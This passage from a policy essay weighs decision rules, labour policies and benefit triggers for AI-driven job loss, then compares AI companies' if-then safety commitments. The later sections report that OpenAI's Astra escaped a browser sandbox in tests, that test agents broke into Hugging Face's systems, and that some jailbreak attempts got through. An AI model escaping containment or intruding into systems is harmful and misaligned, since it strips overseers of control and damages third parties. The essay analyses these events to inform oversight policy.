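Another well-known flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose an adviser proposes a crash programme that would lose 60 in the slow world and nothing in the fast one. The lowest available loss in the fast world is now 0 instead of 10, so the largest regret for stages rises from 25 to 35. The largest regret is still 30 for full preparation and is 60 for the crash programme, so the rule now picks full preparation instead of stages. An adviser who wanted full preparation could therefore get it by adding a more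 extreme proposal to the list.

Both rules also depend on which futures are on the list. If the minister leaves out the fast world, waiting has no loss and is the best choice under every rule. If she includes it, both rules give the same answer whether its probability is 1% or 90%. At 1%, the staged option has an expected loss of about 10, compared with 1 for waiting. At 90%, it has an expected loss of about 33, compared with 12 for full preparation. Few people with even a rough idea of the probability would ignore differences that large.

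Regret is still useful in politics because the largest regret measures the most serious complaint either camp could make afterwards. If the government prepares in stages, the slow camp might complain of 10 wasted points and the fast camp of 25 avoidable ones. A coalition that contains both camps may accept that more easily than a policy one side considers a disaster.

I would start by calculating each option's expected loss for every probability of rapid change that a reasonable adviser might defend. If one option has the lowest expected loss throughout that range, advisers don't need to agree on a probability. If none does, regret is a useful check.

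### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed another approach, robust decision making, for problems where experts can't agree on probabilities. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast. They simulate it on a computer in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, identify what the futures where it fails have in common, and revise the plan. They wait until the end to ask whether the remaining failures are likely enough to worry about.

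A small version is possible with the figures above. Suppose the minister considers any loss above 40 a failure, and that the loss from stages in the fast world depends on how late help reaches people who lose their jobs:

loss = 10 + 12.5 × years of delay

A delay of two years gives the original loss of 35, and a delay of four years gives 60. The plan fails if the delay is longer than 2.4 years. The minister can investigate the likely delay without knowing anything about AI, by asking how long it would take to pass a law, hire staff and pay three times as many claims. When claims surged during the pandemic, the American unemployment system suffered from errors and fraud.

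She could then revise the plan to include new computer systems and trained staff. Suppose these would add 3 points to the loss in either world but halve the delay. Even if the delay would otherwise have been four years, the loss would be 38 (10 + 25 + 3) in the fast world and 13 in the slow world. The revised plan stays under her limit. Its largest regret is 28, so it also beats full preparation under minimax regret.

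Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base safety measures on what AI systems can do, but say workforce policy can respond to observed labour market effects, such as layoffs. That is reasonable if help can reach workers within a year or two. If it would take four years, the government has to begin before the layoffs appear.

### Six policies in ordinary and rapid conditions

The Chicago Fed survey asked about six specific policies:

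- **Retraining:** displaced workers in industries at high risk of automation get up to $25,000 a year for two years.
- **Unemployment insurance:** workers in those industries get 75% of their former salary for up to 18 months. If they take a lower-paid job, wage insurance covers half the difference for up to two years.
- **Basic income:** every adult citizen gets $1,000 a month, and a 15% tax on goods and services pays for it.
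- **Job guarantee:** any adult who wants one gets a public job at $15 an hour or more, with benefits.
- **Compute tax:** heavy users of electricity for AI pay $50 per megawatt-hour above a threshold, and consumers receive the money.
- **Public AI investment:** the government spends 0.4% of GDP a year, about $120 billion, on faster AI development.

The next table gives the economists' median forecasts of each policy's effect in 2030, in percentage points. The first figure in each pair is not conditional on any scenario, and the second is conditional on rapid AI progress.

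| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.1 / +0.2 | +0.5 / +1 | 72% | 79% |
| Unemployment insurance | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62% | 64% |
| Basic income | 0 / 0 | −2 / −2 | 37% | 48% |
| Job guarantee | 0 / 0 | +1 / +2 | 14% | 57% |
| Compute tax | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 31% | 55% |
| Public AI investment | +0.3 / +0.2 | 0 / 0 | 56% | 45% |

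If the government cares only about participation, the job guarantee is best in both conditions, so every decision rule picks it. If it cares only about growth, public AI investment is best or tied for best in both, so every rule allows it. The outcome the government cares about therefore matters more here than the decision rule it uses. Retraining is the only policy that improves both measures in both conditions, though it is never the outright best on either. On these forecasts, it fits the usual definition of a robust policy, one that does acceptably in every future even if it is best in none.

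Economic growth and labor force participation leave out much of what these policies are for. Economists expected better unemployment insurance to change neither, but most of them supported it, some because they thought it would keep society stable. The main benefit of unemployment insurance is that people who lose their jobs can still pay their rent. Because the government pays only those people, the insurance costs little if change is slow and helps most if change is fast, though benefits that last longer also give people less reason to look for work quickly.

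The survey's version covers only industries at high risk of automation, which is an avoidable weakness. Officials would have to decide which industries qualify, and a clerk replaced by AI in a low-risk industry would get nothing extra. Eligibility for ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't depend on why someone lost a job, which Dynan and colleagues count among its advantages.

A basic income costs almost the same in either world. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. The economists forecast that even the survey's smaller payment would lead about 5.4 million adults (2% of 270 million) to leave the labour force. That would be a serious loss while employers need workers, but it would hardly matter if there were permanently too few jobs, and a basic income would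 then look much better. Because it is a form of full preparation, a government should adopt it only if the fast world is highly probable.

The value of the job guarantee may depend even more on economic conditions. Many economists feared that it would draw people away from more productive private jobs, but it can't do so on a large scale if those jobs no longer exist. There is a precedent from the mass unemployment of the 1930s, when two federal programmes each employed about 3 million people in a labour force of about 50 million. Building work needs more skill and equipment now than it did then, so Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people instead.

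The survey's job guarantee would run short of money in the fast world. A 0.5% tax on goods and services would fund it. Under the survey's assumption that a 0.7% tax raises $120 billion, a 0.5% tax would raise about $86 billion a year. A full-time job at $15 an hour costs $31,200 a year in wages, so the tax would fund roughly 2.7 million jobs before the cost of benefits, materials or managers. Ten million jobs would cost at least $312 billion a year.

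The compute tax raises more revenue as AI use grows. A data centre that drew 1,000 megawatts all year would pay about $433 million. But the survey's version sends the money to all consumers, so a laid-off clerk would get no more than anyone else. If the revenue funded unemployment insurance instead, that funding would rise at roughly the time people needed it. Economists who opposed the tax worried that it would slow investment or push data centres abroad.

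The loss table assumes that the government's choice doesn't change the probability of each scenario. That assumption fails for public AI investment, which one economist expected to raise growth by making rapid AI progress more likely. If the investment raised the chance of mass unemployment from 14% to 18%, the expected loss from waiting would rise from 14 to 18. A government that wants the extra growth should therefore prepare its labour policies at the same time. Only 21% of superforecasters supported public AI investment, a far smaller share than among the economists.

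The survey question about support named no scenario, so we can't infer from the answers what people would want in the fast world. Dynan and colleagues cite another survey, in which 12,000 Americans were asked to imagine that machines did almost all paid work. Guaranteed public jobs were the most popular response, at 39%, compared with 31% for a universal payment. An economist who opposes a job guarantee today could consistently support a law that would create one only if unemployment became very high.

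### Whether retraining deserves its popularity

Retraining had the most support of the six policies in every group, perhaps more because of its low cost than because of its results. A small payroll tax pays for it, and few objections can be made to teaching skills.

The economists' forecast looks optimistic. Half a percentage point of participation is about 1.35 million people. Even if one in five trainees would have left the labour force without the training, which would be a large effect for such a programme, the programme would have to train nearly 7 million people by 2030, in ordinary conditions, to achieve the forecast. That is more than twice the number AI keeps out of work at any one time in the third of the four scenarios.

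Dynan and colleagues review mixed evidence on retraining. Government training programmes in the United States have produced few large and lasting gains in earnings. The best results come from programmes that train people for industries with local worker shortages and help them with other problems while they study. However, these programmes screen their applicants, so a national programme that had to accept everyone might do worse.

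The closest precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which from 1962 helped people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It is closed to anyone laid off after June 2022. One study found that its training and other support raised earnings over the following decade, but the gain had faded by the end of that period. The researcher suggests it faded because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted.

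If he is right, retraining should pay off less when AI improves faster. The survey's programme costs up to $50,000 per person. If the gain in earnings shrinks steadily to nothing over ten years, the total gain is five times the first year's, so the training has to raise earnings by $10,000 in the first year to cover that cost. If the gain shrinks to nothing over four years, the first-year gain has to be $25,000. Yet the economists expected retraining to raise participation twice as much under rapid AI progress. A few of them worried that AI would advance faster than people could retrain, and I find that more convincing than the median forecast.

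Wage insurance has better evidence behind it but gets less attention. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 and over, covering half of their drop in pay, up to a fixed limit, for as long as two years. Karger and colleagues cite a study which found that it shortened unemployment by about four months, raised total earnings by more than $18,000, and paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. The Chicago Fed survey combined wage insurance with unemployment benefits in one package, so we can't tell how many people would support it alone.

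Wage insurance only pays people who find another job, so it would do little for those who couldn't find one in the fast world. The studies of retraining come from periods when there was other work to train for, so their results may not hold when there isn't. A government that relied on these two policies would be well prepared for the third of the four scenarios but not for mass unemployment. For that, it would need better unemployment insurance at first, and public jobs later if unemployment stayed high.

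### Starting small and finding out

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that governments collect better data and design and test programmes of wage insurance and applied training, which make sense to the alarmed, the patient and the excited alike. Dynan and colleagues similarly suggest starting a modern form of Trade Adjustment Assistance on a small scale, because it is easier to expand a programme than to create one in a crisis. People will keep losing jobs to trade and technology even if AI has less effect than forecast, so the money would not be wasted.

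A trial would be most useful if it also measured which kind of help works. A state could invite 10,000 people who had recently lost office jobs and assign them by lottery to short courses designed with local employers, to wage insurance, to both or to neither. The trial should include clerical and administrative workers, since a study that Dynan and colleagues cite finds that many of those most exposed to AI would struggle to move into other work. If the trial started in 2027, the state would know by 2029 who had found work and at what pay, a year before Amodei's forecast period ends. It would also know how many weeks its offices had taken to make the first payments, which the minister needs to know to decide whether preparing in stages is fast enough.

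## Safety thresholds and benefit triggers: policies that wait for evidence

A minister who prepares in stages can decide in advance when each stage begins by setting a trigger, a measured value at which a policy takes effect. Someone who gives mass unemployment a 3% chance would probably refuse to spend $312 billion a year on ten million public jobs now. But they might accept a law that creates the jobs only if unemployment passes 10%, because its expected cost would be about $9 billion a year (0.03 × $312 billion). Someone who thinks mass unemployment is likely could support the same law, as long as both people agree on the measure and trust the government to act on it.

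### Benefits that lengthen automatically

The United States has had a policy of this kind since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme normally pays people for another 13 weeks after they have used up their ordinary unemployment insurance. The trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, which counts only people claiming state benefits, as a share of the workers whom the insurance covers. A state must pay if:

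r ≥ 5% and r ≥ 1.2 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ 2

Here r is the insured rate over the latest 13 weeks, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates for the same weeks one and two years earlier. The Hawaii Department of Labor explains that payments stop when either condition fails.

The second condition, the look-back, prevents a state with permanently high unemployment from paying extended benefits indefinitely, but it would also cut off help in a long slump. Suppose AI pushes a state's insured rate from 2% to 5.5%, where it stays. The rate is 275% of the look-back average in the first year and 147% in the second. In the third year it is 100%, so the extended benefits end even though just as many people are claiming benefits.

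A gradual rise might never trigger the payments. If the insured rate grew by a tenth every year, for instance from 5% to 5.5%, it would always be about 115% of the average for the previous two years, just short of the required 120%.

States can add more generous triggers. One drops the look-back once the insured rate reaches 6%, and all but 12 states had adopted it, according to the *Background Paper on The Federal Extended Benefits* (2015) from NELP, a group that campaigns for workers. Another uses the total unemployment rate, the figure usually in the news, which must reach 6.5% and be at least 110% of the rate in either of the previous two years. *Extended Benefit Triggers* (1994) found that triggers based on total unemployment reached substantially more of the people who had run out of ordinary benefits.

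The choice of measure mattered in Arizona in 2020. Extended unemployment payments began there on 14 June, about three months after the pandemic closed businesses. The Department of Labor's weekly *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020) put the insured unemployment rate at 5.10% on 29 November and 4.78% a week later, and the payments ended on 12 December. Yet the three-month average of total unemployment was rising, from 6.9% to 7.4% in the notice of 20 December.

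People who use up their ordinary benefits are no longer counted in the insured unemployment rate. The rate can therefore fall because many people have been out of work for a long time, which is when they need the extension. Arizona would have kept paying extended benefits under the optional trigger based on total unemployment.

The rule operated as written, and no official had to decide each week whether to follow it. But Congress has not relied on it, and has passed temporary extensions in recessions (Congressional Research Service, *Extending Unemployment Compensation*, 2013). In February 2009, most workers in high-unemployment states could draw 33 weeks of emergency benefits before the automatic ones began, more than a year after their first claim (NELP, 2015). An automatic rule is reliable when the law fixes the formula, but if the formula is badly chosen, people still depend on a new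 vote.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have adopted triggers for dangerous capabilities. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the general form: if a model can do X, the company must either have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. Karnofsky helped develop the idea and is married to Anthropic's president, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

His main example is a model that could guide a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model gave that person more than about a 10% chance of success, the company would have to prevent users from getting the advice and terrorists from stealing the model. People who think such a model is decades away would expect this policy to require little more than testing, while people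 who think it is imminent would expect it to require these protections soon.

The real experiment would involve making and releasing a weapon, so companies instead test models on easier tasks, such as answering biology questions. A model that fails these is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, requiring the safeguards when a model comes close to the threshold instead of waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

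### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI had to apply its commitment in August 2026. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) allowed further development only of models whose risk was "high" or lower after safeguards. The second version (2025) is more specific about models with Critical capabilities, the top level, and requires the company to halt development until it has specified what safeguards such a model needs. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

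On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. OpenAI therefore used a buffer, as Karnofsky recommends, but it paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In tests, Astra had escaped the protective barrier around a web browser and run commands on the computer itself. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

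Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on whether the controls it adopted in August count as the standard it was supposed to specify. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. But OpenAI decided for itself what was good enough, since its safety advisers make recommendations and its leaders make the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already argued that nobody could tell what level of assurance would suffice. The 2025 version had also promised an update before any model became Critical, yet Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

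An accident also contributed to the slowdown. Agents in an OpenAI cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to that incident. It held back its largest training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The delays and extra computing are considerable, and they are evidence that a company will accept a delay of weeks, but they are little evidence of whether it would accept a delay of a year.

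### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic also acted on a threshold in May 2025, when it introduced stricter safeguards for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. But in February 2026 it withdrew its broader pledge to pause if it could not keep the risks of a more capable model acceptably low.

Anthropic (2026) explains that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Competition was also part of the reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

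Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have brought expensive safeguards or a pause. The policy had an exception in case a competitor moved ahead without similar safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they recognise that a pause under the old policy would have been a believable warning to governments, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have less effect if the company released the model anyway.

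The change affects Anthropic's threshold of two years of AI progress in a single year, which METR thinks the company may have reached by mid-July. Under the February policy, Anthropic commits to pursuing safety goals once it reaches the threshold, but these goals are public and not binding. Anthropic can also change the policy at any time, and it lists three further versions by the end of May.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, argues that companies should honour the triggers people would have written in 2020, such as a pause if AI behaved deceptively, and that models have now met or nearly met such conditions. But nobody can say what people would have written, and a trigger from 2020 might have been too sensitive. The argument is more useful as a reason to write triggers now, before anyone knows which models will meet them.

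Extended Benefits has been more dependable than the companies' commitments because legislators fixed the formula and officials calculate the rate from routine records. States also don't lose customers to rivals when they pay benefits. AI companies write their own thresholds, run most of the tests, judge the results, and lose money if they stop. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities, and Anthropic's decision supports his warning.

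### Choosing what to measure

A trigger should use a measure whose value will differ depending on which forecast is right. Karger and colleagues asked economists what they expected in 2030 under slow and rapid AI progress. The table compares three of the economists' median forecasts with noise, meaning how far the actual figure might differ from the forecast for reasons other than AI progress.

| Measure in 2030 | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Gap | Assumed noise | Chance of error |
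|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours assisted by AI | 8.0% | 24.2% | 16.2 points | 6 points | 9% |
| Labour force participation | 61.5% | 59.3% | 2.2 points | 3.2 points | 37% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% | 1.0 point | 1.5 points | 37% |

The noise value for participation is roughly the standard deviation of the economists' forecasts. The other two values are illustrative. Recessions can easily move unemployment by 1.5 points, and estimates of AI use could differ by several points between surveys that word the question differently.

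The last column assumes a bell curve and a trigger halfway between the two forecasts. That placement makes a false alarm, where the measure passes the trigger although progress is slow, as likely as a missed alarm, where it doesn't pass although progress is rapid. For unemployment, the trigger is 5.5%, only a third of a standard deviation from either forecast, so it would be wrong 37% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Life satisfaction is also a poor choice, because its ordinary changes are about as large as the gap between forecasts.

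False alarms matter more when the event is rare. If the unemployment trigger went off, the probability of rapid progress would rise from the economists' average of 14% only to:

(0.14 × 0.63) ÷ (0.14 × 0.63 + 0.86 × 0.37) ≈ 22%

With the trigger based on AI-assisted hours, it would rise to about 62%.

An unemployment trigger that goes off in an ordinary recession is a false alarm about AI, but people who have lost their jobs still need money. A government should therefore use AI-assisted hours to decide when to prepare benefits, and start paying them when unemployment reaches the trigger.

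### Setting the level

The halfway point isn't always the best place for a trigger. Raising the level reduces false alarms but misses more real ones. Under the same assumptions, the level with the lowest expected loss is:

trigger = halfway point + (s² ÷ d) × ln(F ÷ M)

Here s is the noise and d is the gap. F is the chance of slow progress multiplied by the loss from a false alarm, and M is the chance of rapid progress multiplied by the loss from a missed one. In the minister's loss table, preparing in stages adds 10 points of loss in the slow world and prevents 65 in the fast one. If rapid progress always brought mass unemployment, F would be 8.6 and M would be 9.1, and the best trigger would be about 16% of working hours.

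If only a quarter of rapid cases brought mass unemployment, preparation would be wasted in the rest. The best trigger would then rise to about 20%, where false alarms fall to 2% but missed alarms rise to 26%. These levels are for 2030, so a trigger for an earlier year should be lower.

A law based on these figures could have three steps:

- **Preparation:** when an official survey finds that AI assists 16% of working hours, benefit offices get money for new computer systems and more staff.
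- **Longer benefits:** when total unemployment averages 6.5% over three months, benefits lengthen in every industry. They return to normal only after the rate has stayed below 6% for six months.
- **Public jobs:** when unemployment averages 10% over three months, the government starts hiring.

None of these steps has a look-back, because permanently high unemployment is one of the outcomes the law is meant to cover. The drawback is that a state whose unemployment is high for reasons unrelated to AI would pay longer benefits indefinitely, and some people would look for work less urgently. The longer benefits end at a lower unemployment rate than the one that starts them, so they don't start and stop every few months when unemployment hovers around 6.5%.

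AI Frontiers argues that governments already collect much of the data they need but don't analyse it to find out which forecast is coming true. A preparation trigger would give them a reason to do so.

Safeguards inside AI models involve the same choice between false and missed alarms. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the stricter checks may also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

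### The cost of late data

A good measure is less useful if it arrives late. Since 2023, the length of task that AI can complete has doubled roughly every four months by METR's estimate. If that continues, the length grows during a delay by a factor of:

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Age of the data | Doublings missed | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 8 months | 2 | 4 times |
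| 12 months | 3 | 8 times |
| 24 months | 6 | 64 times |

The Danish pay records end in December 2024, so they are two years old at the end of 2026. If the length of the tasks AI systems can do doubles every four months, it grows from one hour to 64 hours in that time. With METR's slower estimate, a doubling every 196 days, it grows about 13-fold. AI's effect on pay has not necessarily grown as much, because firms take time to adopt new systems.

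Late data is a bigger problem for safety thresholds than for benefit triggers, since a dangerous capability may cause harm before many firms use it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models made biological weapons easier to produce. The results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

Setting the trigger below the dangerous level creates a buffer that can allow for the delay. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work, and that testing it and building safeguards takes eight months. Task length would double twice in that time, so the trigger should be 40 hours. This works only if tests can measure whether a model can complete 40-hour tasks. METR's tests could not do this reliably in May 2026, before METR added longer tasks.

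### When waiting is worth it

Waiting is valuable if it brings information that could change a decision. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model would enable a cyberattack with a loss of 200 units, and that three more months of testing would delay the model's benefits, for a loss of 4 units. Releasing the model now has an expected loss of 10 units from an attack (0.05 × 200). If the tests were certain to catch the danger, waiting would be better, because it would lose only 4. If they had less than a 40% chance of catching it (4 ÷ 10), waiting would lose more than it saved.

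The answer also depends on whether the company can undo its decision. If it could withdraw the model after a tenth of the damage, releasing it immediately would have an expected loss of only 1, and the extra testing would not be worthwhile. The critique of OpenAI's framework similarly argues that when people can use a model only through the company's servers, small-scale misuse will probably come first, and the company can then withdraw the model.

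That is a good argument when the model stays on the company's servers and the first misuse is small. It doesn't apply to models with public weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody can recall the copies. It also doesn't cover harm during development. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had not been released. In such cases, a company should set its threshold lower and accept more false alarms.

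In labour policy, both acting and waiting can do lasting damage, which is a reason to improve benefit offices now and leave a basic income until later. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small events. Governments can respond to these gradual harms as they appear, if help arrives quickly enough.

A law could remove some of the weaknesses in companies' voluntary promises about dangerous AI capabilities. It could require every company to meet the same standard, written before any model reaches the danger threshold, and have outside auditors decide whether a model has crossed it. If one had, development would stop by default until the auditors accepted the safeguards. A company would have less reason to resist that finding because its domestic rivals would face the same rule.

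Foreign companies might still move ahead, and Karnofsky expects if-then commitments will probably need international coordination. Until that exists, a government might have to allow an exception when a foreign rival releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, which requires the company to publicly announce that it is relaxing its safeguards and to keep them stronger than the rival's. A law could also require the auditors to confirm what the rival has done before the exception applies.
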